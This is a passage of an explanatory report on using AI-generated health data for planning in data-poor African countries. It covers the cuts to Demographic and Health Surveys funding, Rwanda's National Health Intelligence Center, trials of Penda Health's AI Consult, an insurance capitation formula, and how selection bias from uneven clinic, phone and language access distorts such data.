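# Using AI-generated health data to set policy in data-poor regions

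## What AI-generated health data are and why governments use them

AI-generated health data are health data that an AI system collected, classified, predicted or simulated, rather than data that people recorded and coded themselves. They include the log of a chatbot that asked patients about their fevers, but not a nurse's handwritten tally of malaria cases. Health ministries have long used tallies, registers, censuses and surveys to decide how many vaccine doses to order or which districts need a new clinic. Some African governments are starting to use AI-generated data for planning as well.

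Governments use AI-generated health data mostly because their older data are sparse. A data-poor region lacks both complete counts and frequent surveys of births, deaths, illness and use of care. Much of sub-Saharan Africa is data-poor, and the problem worsened in 2025, when the United States stopped funding the largest programme of household health surveys. Around the same time, AI tools were spreading through clinics, and these tools produce data as they run. Whether a government can safely use those data to allocate money and medicines depends on whom they cover and whether any older source exists to check them against.

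### Four kinds of data

AI tools create records as they work. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, gives its clinicians an assistant built on OpenAI's models that checks visit notes and flags possible mistakes. The assistant is meant to improve that day's care, but each visit also leaves a record of symptoms, suspected diagnosis and treatment. Many thousands of these records combined look much like disease statistics, although they cover only people who came to a Penda clinic, not a sample chosen to represent Nairobi or Kenya.

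A second kind is labels that an algorithm assigns. In Vukuzazi, a health screening programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, software scored chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and people who scored above a set threshold were sent for a sputum test. Other algorithms assign causes of death from interviews with bereaved families, a method called verbal autopsy. When these labels are added up, the total does not show how many were wrong.

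Another kind of AI-generated health data is predictions for places that nobody measured. In 2018 a team led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, published maps of stunting and wasting among young children in 51 African countries, divided into five-by-five-kilometre squares. Survey teams had visited only a small fraction of the squares. The team estimated values for the rest with a combination of machine-learning and geostatistical models, which used the survey data and variables known everywhere, such as vegetation and travel time to a large settlement.

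Synthetic records describe people who do not exist. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, researchers at Virginia Tech built a synthetic population whose ages, households and movements resembled those of real Liberians. They simulated the epidemic's spread through this population to help planners choose sites for treatment units. This was an older kind of simulation. Newer methods train a generative model on real patient records and use it to create records of invented patients.

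The stunting maps and the synthetic data for Liberia both had to come from models trained on older data. This is easy to forget when people present AI as a way around missing statistics.

### The sources they supplement

Four older sources do most of the work in African health planning.

| Source | What it records | How often | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil registration | Births, deaths, causes of death, marriages, divorces | Continuously | In law, everyone; in practice, people whose family or hospital reports the event |
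| Census | Age, sex and household of each resident, and in some countries recent deaths | About every ten years | Everyone the census-takers reach |
| Household surveys | Child deaths, vaccination, nutrition, contraception, HIV and more | About every five years for the largest programme | A random sample of households |
| Routine data | Visits, diagnoses, vaccinations, medicines | Usually monthly | People who use a clinic or a community health worker |

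Routine data are the counts that clinics and community health workers report as part of their daily work. Staff typically add up their registers at the end of the month, and the totals go into DHIS2, the open-source software that most African health ministries use to store them. Routine data arrive quickly and describe local conditions, but they leave out people who never reach a clinic.

Richer countries rely on civil registration for mortality data, but in Africa it is the weakest of the four sources. According to WHO's fact sheet *Civil registration and vital statistics*, 10% of deaths are registered in the WHO African Region, compared with 98% in the European Region, and nearly 40% of deaths worldwide go unregistered. The regional figures come from an assessment that is some years old, and this lack of recent data is part of the problem.

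Registering a death does not establish its cause, either. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), about 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause for about 21 million of those deaths, and a cause precise enough to be meaningful for only about 12 million. African registrars want at least 80% of deaths registered, with good cause-of-death data. APAI-CRVS's *Annual Expert Group Meeting for Registrar Generals* (2026), the concept note for their July 2026 meeting, lists underfunding, fragmented systems and low coverage among the persistent obstacles.

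### Samples, bias and denominators

An invented district can illustrate the statistical terms that recur in arguments about these data. It has 1,000 children under one year old, of whom 600 live in the town and 400 in distant villages. Health workers have vaccinated 540 of the town children and 160 of the village children, so true coverage is 700 in 1,000, or 70%.

Suppose a health officer writes all 1,000 names on slips of paper and draws 100 of them blind. She has a probability sample, one in which every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of selection (here, one in ten). About 95% of the time, she will find between about 61 and 79 vaccinated children. Her estimate is rough, but she can calculate its margin of error.

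Now suppose the ministry instead estimates coverage from the records of a chatbot for parents, whose users include the families of 300 town children and 20 village children. If these children are vaccinated at the same rates as their neighbours, 278 of the 320 have had their vaccine, and the ministry's estimate is 87%. The dataset is three times the size of the officer's, but the estimate is much further from the truth. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when inclusion in the dataset is related to what is being measured. Adding more users in the same proportions would not correct it, because the estimate would still be 87%.

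Representativeness is how closely the people in a dataset match the population a policy should serve, in the ways that matter to the policy. The chatbot's families might match the district's on the children's months of birth, for example, and still be useless for setting vaccination policy.

The denominator is the number of people a count is divided by to get a rate. The clinics in the example gave 700 vaccinations. With the true number of children, 1,000, coverage is 70%. An outdated projection of 800 children would give 87.5%, which is wrong but plausible, while a projection of 650 would give 108%, which is obviously wrong. Even an algorithm that counted every vaccination perfectly would need a separate figure for the number of children, and that figure is usually based on a census.

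Ghana's death register shows the same bias on a national scale. *Completeness of death registration in Ghana* (Agyei-Asabere, Bawah and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2022 register with the censuses of 2010 and 2021, in which households reported deaths over the previous twelve months. The register held 50,992 deaths, of which 407, or 0.8%, were of children under five. In the 2021 census, children under five accounted for 10,717 of 132,199 deaths, or about 8%. A planner who relied on the register, or on a model trained on it, would greatly underestimate deaths among young children.

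In Ghana, families register the deaths of older people and of workers in formal jobs because heirs need a certificate to claim a pension or an estate. Many people regard the death of a young person as a "bad death" and leave it unrecorded, particularly far from a health facility. Muslim families bury their dead within 24 hours, often before anyone can issue a certificate. Registration also varies by region. Agyei-Asabere and colleagues estimate that the register captures nearly 70% of deaths in Greater Accra and barely 8% in the Oti Region.

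The study gives two national figures for the completeness of death registration, 28.7% and 56%, which are based on different data. The higher figure comes from methods that compare two censuses, and it uses the deaths households reported to census-takers as a stand-in for registered deaths. The lower figure uses the register itself, so it is the better guide to how much the register misses. It also needs an estimate of child mortality from outside the register, which came from Ghana's 2022 Demographic and Health Survey.

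### The Demographic and Health Surveys after 2025

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are that kind of outside check for much of the world. From 1984 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for most of the programme and an American company, ICF, ran it. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes large, nationally representative surveys carried out in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years. They cover maternal and child health, mortality, births, income, education, water and, more recently, diseases such as HIV and malaria. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* points out that the anaemia rate among young children in northern Uganda, 66% in 2016, is known because a DHS team tested them.

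International estimates depend on the DHS programme, especially for the least developed countries. DHS surveys supplied 16% of the under-five mortality data behind the UN's 2024 population estimates. For the least developed countries, they supplied 57% of the under-five mortality data and 48% of the adult mortality data. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports these figures from a May 2026 meeting, where John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division, presented them.

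The US government terminated the Demographic and Health Surveys programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys*. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the cancelled contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run from 2024 to 2029. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, and 25 countries had surveys in progress at the time, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a committee of the British Parliament. For months the website stayed online, but no new data were added and new projects could not get access. Some researchers feared that the archive would disappear and shared datasets without permission.

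The programme has continued with new funding. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of $39 million through June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. PRB reports that by May 2026 ICF had released six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys were under way. Countries and donors such as the World Bank, UNICEF and the Global Fund also pay for surveys. In Côte d'Ivoire, teams working on a joint survey with UNICEF's household survey programme had completed 37.8% of data collection by early July 2026, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026).

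The surviving programme is narrower, though. At the end of August 2026, Abdel Ghany said it had stopped training and technical support for countries, research on survey methods, and data collection outside the fewer than 15 priority countries that the emergency money covers. ICF was still looking for donors, and there was no clear governance structure for a reformed programme. Asked in effect what happens when the grant ends, Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said, "I don't really know what the result will be." A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

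National statistical offices are poorly placed to fill the gap. The same UN task force sent a questionnaire to offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries, and 45 of the 68 that replied had lost funding since January 2025 (*A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, 2025). The offices that replied may differ from those that did not, and the task force warns against generalising from them.

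AI can also help with the surveys themselves. ICF is developing tools to process raw survey data, answer plain-language questions about them and draft country reports. In a test on Lesotho's final report, which the developers had held back from training, the first draft was 86% accurate. These tools shorten the wait between fieldwork and publication, but people still have to visit households to collect the data.

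### The case for AI-generated data

Supporters of AI-generated data say it shortens the wait for information. A ministry that surveys its people every five years may be budgeting from answers that mothers gave four years ago, while records from a clinic's software assistant can arrive the same day. The data can also cost less. A survey has to pay teams to travel to every sampled village, but one more record from software that a clinic already runs costs next to nothing. AI-generated data can also offer more local detail, since a predicted map has a number for every square. National surveys usually interview enough households for reliable figures on a region but seldom enough for a district, which is the level at which vaccines and medicines have to be distributed.

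*Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in African health space* (2025) argues in general terms that AI could make disease surveillance and resource allocation more accurate and efficient, and could help governments fit policies to particular health disparities. It also outlines a framework for simulating a policy's effects in advance. In *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, King, Oseku and colleagues (2026) describe an "explosion" in available African health data over five to ten years, which they attribute to better electricity and internet and the spread of digital health tools. The 59 health workers, researchers, policymakers and community representatives in their study saw two main uses for AI, which were making up for a lack of skilled staff and identifying the patients or activities that matter most. They also worried about biased data. Rwanda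 has set up a National Health Intelligence Center to bring its health data together for planners.

Researchers have tested little of this promise. Tapera and Mgutshini (2026), in *Between the hype and harm*, reviewed the literature on AI and health equity in sub-Saharan Africa and found 23 sources that met their criteria. Four were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews, commentaries, ethical arguments and policy reports. South Africa and Nigeria were heavily represented, and Central Africa hardly at all. The shortage of empirical evidence weakens the pessimists' case as much as the optimists', since the warnings about bias and exclusion in the same literature also rest mostly on argument.

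Funders are investing in AI ahead of the evidence. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to widening access to AI (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). Bill Gates argues that, without intervention, companies will build the best tools for customers who can pay, and the people with the most to gain will wait. About 40% of the money is for health care, 40% for education, 10% for agriculture and 10% for digital foundations such as datasets in languages that current tools handle badly.

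The Gates Foundation will spend roughly $400 million over two years on AI in health care, including diagnostics, decision support for frontline workers, tools for maternal and newborn care, and the discovery of drugs and vaccines. The list does not include statistics for policy, but diagnostic and decision-support tools leave records and assign labels, so the supply of AI-generated health data will grow even if nobody designed them for planning. By comparison, the foundation is spending $39 million over three years to keep the DHS running. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expects the AI figure to rise. He also said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

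## How clinic and community records reach a planning decision

Rwanda is a good example because its government has tried to connect every step between a village health record and a budget. In April 2025 the Ministry of Health opened the National Health Intelligence Center in Kigali. The ministry's *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (2025) lists the centre's data sources, including DHIS2, electronic medical records, civil registration, medicine stocks, emergency services, staffing, the census and surveys such as the DHS. Software cleans these data, puts them into common formats, stores them together and displays the results on dashboards.

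Suppose a community health worker in eastern Rwanda visits a three-year-old boy with a fever and enters the case on her phone. The record goes through several steps before it can affect how much malaria medicine the district gets, and the numbers can change at each one. A person or software has to identify the illness, and other software has to match the entry with any other records of the same fever. Analysts then divide the number of cases by a population and project the rate forward, and an official decides what to send.

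### Entering the case

Rwanda has 58,000 community health workers, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). When the centre opened, The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that they enter data on smartphones and that the data then go to the centre. But in January 2026 the Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* (2026) put the number using the electronic community record at just over 20,000, or about one in three. eBuzima, the electronic record for clinics and hospitals, was running in an estimated 60% of facilities. Kigali receives no record of a child whom no health worker sees. If the boy's health worker still uses paper, the record of his fever probably arrives later and with less detail, perhaps as one case in a monthly total.

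Switching health workers from paper records to phones can distort trends in the data. If workers with phones report more of the fevers they treat than workers with paper, fever will seem to rise in each district as the phones arrive. Analysts can correct for this only if they know when each worker switched.

Some of the people who supply the data also have an interest in the totals. The centre monitors hospital managers against their performance contracts, and the Global Fund, which finances work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, bases its payments to Rwanda on agreed targets. Both arrangements are reasons to check the figures against a source that doesn't affect anyone's payments, though neither proves that anyone has inflated a figure.

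### AI Consult and the clinical record

If the health worker refers the boy to a clinic, software may comment on his diagnosis. Rwanda already uses AI to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and an app helps community health workers recognise mpox lesions. The best evidence on how such tools change a record comes from Kenya, where Penda Health's clinics use AI Consult, the assistant described earlier.

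Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Each time the officer moves on from a field in the electronic record, such as the notes or the diagnosis, the software sends the text so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours. Green needs no action, yellow is advice the officer can open, and red is a pop-up she has to acknowledge before continuing. She can ignore the advice or change the entry, and the model checks any changed entry again. Anyone who later counts diagnoses sees the entry as it stood after these exchanges.

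*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of settling in, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and examining patients, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

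The doctors rated written records, however, so some of the improvement may be in the writing. A clinician who asked about a cough but forgot to record the answer would look worse than one who recorded it. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Pairs of doctors who rated the same record also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When GPT-4.1 rated the records, the measured fall in treatment errors rose to 22%, from 13% with the doctors' ratings. The clinicians had been writing for a different language model, and Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger fall may be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

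*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that tested an almost identical tool and followed patients more closely. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. That happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a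 smaller benefit. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis.

Expert reviewers read 2,000 of the records and rated those written with AI higher for diagnosis, completeness and treatment plan. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Unless the software marks copied text, nobody reading the record later can tell the clinician's observations from the model's wording.

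Clinicians using AI Consult classed 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool may have identified people who already had diabetes, which would have moved them out of the "at risk" group. The difference may also be due to chance, because they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. They found no clear difference in diagnoses of high blood pressure or malnutrition. If the effect is real, a ministry comparing a district that uses the tool with one that doesn't would see a difference in recorded diabetes risk that came from the software.

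Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the AI Consult tool and says that otherwise the child "would have just gone home". The referral was good for him, but referrals like it may lead clinics with the tool to report more heart defects than clinics without it, even if the children are equally healthy.

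The wording of the tool's instructions also affects what clinicians record. Penda's staff wrote them so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. They also wanted fuller medical histories, but relaxed that requirement because it triggered too many alerts. They kept revising the instructions during the first month of use. Any such edit can change how often clinicians record a temperature, and an analyst who saw recorded fevers jump that month might suspect an outbreak.

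In Penda's first study, the tool ran in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access, checking every entry and logging alerts without displaying them. The first version of an entry drew a red alert in 45–50% of these clinicians' visits throughout the study. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the figure fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to anticipate the alerts. A ministry could keep some clinicians in shadow mode to estimate how far the prompts were shifting its statistics.

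### Horizon 1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, an AI initiative that OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes as a $50 million commitment of funding and technology for 1,000 African primary-care clinics and their communities. The partners aim to reach all 1,000 clinics by 2028. They are starting with a pilot in Rwanda and plan to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026).

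In July 2026 allAfrica still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan and gave no count of clinics reached or results for patients. The stated aims include better resource allocation as well as better diagnosis, so the partners expect the tools to influence planning. Clinics will presumably join at different times. If the tools change records as AI Consult did, some illnesses will appear to become more or less common at each clinic soon after it joins.

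### Merging and counting

By now the boy's fever may be recorded in several places: the health worker's phone, the clinic's record, a laboratory system, an insurance claim and a monthly total in DHIS2. Software has to count all of these as one illness. If it matches people by name and date of birth, it can miss a case by merging two boys who share both, or add one by counting a boy twice because two clerks spelled his name differently. Using the same identity number across systems would help, and Rwanda is rolling out a digital identification system.

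Duplicates are harder to remove from monthly totals than from individual records. If a clinic reports only that it saw 212 fever cases in a month, no software can work out which of them a community health worker also reported.

Matching can work very well under good conditions. Research assistants in the Penda trial enrolled patients in person, in a single clinic network with a single record system, and linked all but 13 of 10,591 people to their medical records. A national hub, however, has to join systems that different agencies built for different purposes. Rwanda's insurance claims, for example, do not separate visits to a health centre from visits to the small health posts it runs, and nobody systematically records how many posts each centre has. If one post stopped seeing patients, the claims might show only a small drop in the centre's total visits.

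Connecting its data systems has sped up Rwanda's health reporting. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Rwanda Is Using Data to Deliver Better Health Care* (2026) reports that facility managers used to spend two or three days at the end of each month recording data by hand, and that the data took two months to reach a form national officials could act on. Records can now go directly to the national level. The institute advised on the project and placed a data scientist in the design team, so it is not neutral, but its claim is specific and plausible.

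### Choosing a denominator

To compare districts, an analyst has to divide the number of fevers in each district by the number of people there. Rwanda's community health insurance scheme covers most of the population, so its membership list is an obvious source for the second number. Olaniyi, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Approach to Capitation Reform in Rwanda*, had to make several assumptions to use it. Some households pay only part of the annual fee, which makes it unclear whether they are still members, so the team inferred this from the date of the record's last update. The data also gave only current membership, so the team assumed the numbers had been much the same a year earlier.

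The health ministry assigns each village to a health centre, but patients can go elsewhere. At the median centre, 44% of visits are by people from outside its area, and only 43% of local members' visits take place at their own centre.

A health centre with 20,000 members that treats 1,000 fevers in three months appears to have a rate of 50 fevers per 1,000 people. If the centre matches both medians and fevers follow the same pattern as other visits, 560 of those patients are local, and other facilities treated about 740 more fevers among local people. The local total is then about 1,300 fevers, or 65 per 1,000 people. If a centre instead draws many patients from neighbouring areas, its own population would seem sicker than it is.

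### Forecasts and the centre's record so far

The centre has an AI lab that works on prediction and on tools to support medical decisions. allAfrica lists its four areas of work as infrastructure, research and development, training AI specialists, and validation. At the opening, staff told The New Times that models could eventually flag individual women at high risk of pregnancy complications for their doctors.

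Much of this has not happened yet. In July 2026 the ministry named predictive health intelligence as the focus of a planned expansion with the Gates Foundation, and the Tony Blair Institute listed AI tools among the next steps. The centre's main work so far seems to be collecting, joining and displaying data. Its future forecasts will have a weakness, because a model that learns from reported cases predicts reported cases, which can differ from actual cases. If a clinic runs out of malaria tests one June, it will confirm fewer cases that month, and the model may forecast too few cases for the following June.

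The ministry intends the centre to inform outbreak warnings, resource allocation and health policy. It says the centre has already shortened waiting times, improved ambulance dispatch, strengthened disease surveillance and helped direct resources to the right places. There is little outside evidence for these claims. The most detailed accounts come from the ministry, the Tony Blair Institute and the Global Fund, which helped pay for the systems that send data to the centre. None of these accounts compares places or periods with and without the centre in a way that could isolate its effect. The Tony Blair Institute reports a 60% fall in average waiting times, but this was at one Kigali hospital that had installed its own new record system.

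The most important claim is that maternal mortality fell by 30% in two years. According to allAfrica, Yvan Butera, the minister of state for health, made this claim in September 2026 and gave part of the credit to technology, including electronic records that link community health workers, health centres and hospitals. Linked records could well help a midwife spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the fall is not yet evidence that better data led to better planning. The centre had been open for only about 17 of those 24 months, and Rwanda was expanding its health workforce over the same period. Researchers have tested the connection between data and planning more directly in Sierra Leone, where the government used an AI system to allocate medicines.

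### A payment formula built on insurance claims

Rwanda's community health insurance scheme is the clearest example of how records can be used to set funding. The scheme used to reimburse health centres for each service, which created paperwork and delays and gave staff a reason to overtreat. The Rwanda Social Security Board, which runs the scheme, planned to start replacing these reimbursements in November 2025 with capitation, a fixed advance payment for looking after a population. Olaniyi and colleagues, from the board and the Barcelona company Causal Foundry, designed the capitation formula with Gates Foundation support.

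The study used claims from a national platform that has logged the diagnosis, treatment and cost of each primary-care visit since 2023. People entered these claims, and the method is ordinary linear regression, so the study hardly counts as an example of AI. But a ministry could apply the same method to AI-generated records, and the same problem would arise.

The annual payment to a health centre is

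Payment = (A × U × M) + (B × I)

- M is the number of insured members in the centre's area.
- U is the number of visits a member typically makes to their own centre in a year. The team sorted centres into five groups by the share of local members' visits they attract, and used the median for each group.
- A is an amount per local visit. It has three possible values, depending on whether people in the area use primary care a little, a moderate amount or a lot, wherever they go for it.
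- I is the number of visits by people from outside the area, and B is the amount paid for each.

The team chose the values of A and B that brought the formula's payments as close as possible to each centre's actual spending from July 2023 to June 2024. A was 912 Rwandan francs for low-use areas, 1,278 for medium-use areas and 1,562 for high-use areas, and B was 1,126 francs.

A centre with 20,000 members, a typical 0.664 visits per member and 10,000 outside visits would get about 28.2 million francs if its area counted as medium-use, but about 23.4 million, or 17% less, if it counted as low-use. People might use less care because they are healthy, or because they live a three-hour walk from the clinic or can't afford the patient's share of the fee. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so an area where people have trouble reaching or paying for care would get less money even though it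 needs more.

The formula reproduces past spending fairly well. When the team refitted it on 500 random subsets of the data, the values of A and B barely changed. About 55% of centres would have received less than before, mostly by small amounts, while about 20% would have received at least a fifth more. The team also used data from late 2024 to test a correction for centres whose patient numbers had shifted sharply. With the correction, the number of centres underpaid by more than 30% fell from 20 to 6, and the number overpaid by more than 30% rose from 42 to 58. The team accepted the extra overpayments because an underpaid clinic may have to cut services.

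All of these tests measure agreement with what the insurer used to pay, which differs from what patients needed. Past spending included unnecessary care. In the same claims, the team found many facilities where staff gave antibiotics in more than 90% of children's visits for upper respiratory infections, which are often viral. Past spending also left out visits that sick people needed but did not make.

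The team used the same test to choose which information went into the formula. They tried adding population density, region and staffing, but dropped them because they did little to improve predictions of past spending. If a remote district has many sick people who cannot reach a clinic, its past spending is low. A variable that identified those people would make the predictions worse, so a team using this test would drop it.

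Olaniyi and colleagues acknowledge that past reimbursements are "not necessarily an ideal standard", but they had a good reason to stay close to them, because a clinic that suddenly lost a third of its income might have to send staff home. The formula is a sensible way to avoid such disruption during a reform. To find out whether it matches need, the insurer would have to compare its payments with data from outside the claims, such as a household survey that asks parents whether a child had a fever and whether they sought care.

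The reform may also make the claims less reliable. A health centre that failed to log the boy's fever used to lose about 1,200 francs, the median cost of a visit, but under capitation it loses nothing immediately. Olaniyi and colleagues warn that staff will have less reason to report accurately and on time. The insurer plans to use these reports to set future payments.

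## People and places the data miss

Rwanda's insurance claims leave out the visits that sick people needed but did not make, and AI-generated health data have the same weakness. An illness appears in these data only if the sick person reaches a clinic that has the software, or uses a phone, and speaks a language the tool can handle. Some people drop out at each step. They are more often poor, rural and female than those who remain, and their health tends to differ too, so the remaining records do not represent the whole population.

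### Reaching a clinic that keeps digital records

In 2018 Paul Ouma and colleagues mapped the public hospitals of sub-Saharan Africa and estimated that 29% of the population lived more than two hours from the nearest one. Health centres are usually closer, but distance still affects who comes. A mother may carry a child with a mild fever for twenty minutes, but she is unlikely to walk for three hours unless the child is very ill. A health centre's records will therefore contain few cases from distant villages, and most of those will be severe.

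Fees also keep people away from clinics, so a change in fees can look like a change in health. After Uganda abolished fees at public clinics in 2001, outpatient visits rose sharply. Many of the new patients had presumably been falling ill before, but no one had recorded it.

Phone and clinic data can miss people because of their legal status. Most African governments require identification to register a SIM card, so people without papers often depend on someone else's number. Migrants may also avoid clinics for fear of the authorities or their neighbours. In 2025, members of Operation Dudula, a South African anti-migrant group, stood at clinic gates and turned away patients who could not show South African identity documents. Those clinics' records don't distinguish migrants who went home untreated from those who were never ill. The data also miss people who refuse to let a clinic reuse their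 information.

A patient who does reach a clinic may find that it keeps its records on paper, as many clinics still do even in Rwanda. Tapera and Mgutshini cite research in which Ugandan health leaders named poor digital infrastructure and a lack of trained staff as major barriers to using AI in routine care. AI tools are easiest to install where there is already reliable electricity and an internet connection, so a country's first AI-generated records will probably come from its better-equipped clinics.

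### Phones and networks

Some services reach patients by phone instead of at a clinic. Most Africans live within range of a mobile internet signal. *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the share outside coverage at 9% in 2024. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, puts it at 14% for the same year, and 25% in rural areas, according to Nairametrics' *Only 38% of Africa's population used internet in 2024* (2025). The ITU's Africa region excludes North Africa, which may explain much of the difference. The places without a signal are mostly rural, poor and sparsely populated, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

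A far larger group, 63% of the population, has a signal but does not use mobile internet. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of people worldwide use the internet in 2026. In Africa, 36% of people were online in 2025, including 55% of city dwellers and 21% of rural people, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. In low-income countries, most of which are African, 57% of people own a mobile phone and 32% use the internet, according to the latest ITU figures, reported in Wang (2026), *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*.

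The number of people a phone service can reach depends heavily on the kind of phone it requires. The women's figures below, for sub-Saharan Africa in 2025, come from GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) and a summary of it by ITWeb (2026), a South African technology news site. The men's figures are calculated from GSMA's published gender gaps, which measure how much less likely women are than men to own or use something.

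| What the service needs | Women who have it | Men who have it | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mobile phone of any kind | 72% | about 80% | 10% |
| A smartphone | 34% | about 44% | 22% |
| Use of mobile internet | 35% | about 47% | 26% |

Kenya's PROMPTS, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message, works on any phone. An app that offered the same advice over the internet could reach only about half as many women. Those it missed would be disproportionately rural, because the gender gap in mobile internet use is 34% in rural areas and 21% in towns. Women who are online also have fewer ways to connect than men. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that among Rwandans who use the internet, 77% of women and 63% of men do so only by phone.

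GSMA based its estimates for 2025 on more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 low- and middle-income countries and used statistical modelling to fill in the rest. An online survey could not have produced these estimates because it would have missed everyone who is offline.

Counts of phone owners also don't show who is using each phone. If a woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot on her husband's phone, the service may record them as those of a man his age. She may also avoid asking about contraception or violence on a phone he can read. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, as may happen if the women who experience the most violence at home are the least able to report it.

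### Language and literacy

Cost, literacy and digital skills are the main barriers keeping women offline, according to ITWeb's summary of the GSMA report. A text service requires users who can read, and a voice service requires software that can process their language. Africa has well over a thousand languages, and AI tools handle most of them poorly. Some speakers of these languages will give up on a tool and be missing from its data, and the tool may wrongly record the symptoms of those who keep using it.

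A survey about AI shows how strongly language and schooling can filter who takes part. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, surveyed 672 members of the "general population" in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa about AI in health care. The survey was online and in English. Participants needed at least a high-school diploma, had to say that they could read complex technical English very well, and had to be at least somewhat familiar with AI. The team sensibly wanted well-informed answers, but these conditions excluded most of the general population.

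About 70% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, 87% were under 40 and 60% were men. Between 74% and 78% said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. The team chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 3–4 percentage points for the five countries together. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling from the people who could have taken part. It doesn't indicate how a farmer who left school at twelve would have answered. The team still presents its findings to policymakers as evidence that the public is more accepting of AI than experts are.

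These filters overlap. A woman who lives far from a clinic is more likely to have little money, no smartphone and few years of school, so multiplying the separate percentages would exaggerate how many people are missing. But the overlap also means that the same people are missing from one dataset after another, so a ministry can't fill the gap in its clinic records by adding data from a chatbot.

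### Calculating the error

How much the missing people distort an average depends on three quantities. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any set of accurate records

Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- The error is the average in the records minus the true average in the population.
- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the records and the thing being measured. It is zero if inclusion has nothing to do with the outcome.
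- f is the share of the population in the records.
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no outcome it is never more than 0.5.

The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly no matter how people came to be in the records, but it assumes that the recorded values are true.

In a hypothetical country, 10 million women gave birth in the past few years, 60% of them in a health facility. A digital service has records on 500,000 of these women, so f is 0.05 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 4.36. With 60% of women in one group and 40% in the other, σ is 0.49. If ρ is 0.02, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, the error is 0.02 × 4.36 × 0.49, or 0.043. Among the women in the records, 64.3% gave birth in a facility, 4.3 percentage points above the true figure.

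A small difference in coverage is enough to produce a correlation of 0.02. In this example, the service has records on 5.4% of the women who gave birth in a facility and 4.5% of those who gave birth elsewhere, a difference nobody running the service would notice. An analyst who treated the records as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points for the 64.3% estimate, but the estimate is off by about thirty times that much.

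Meng's identity also gives the number of randomly chosen people who would provide an equally accurate estimate. For a large population this is approximately

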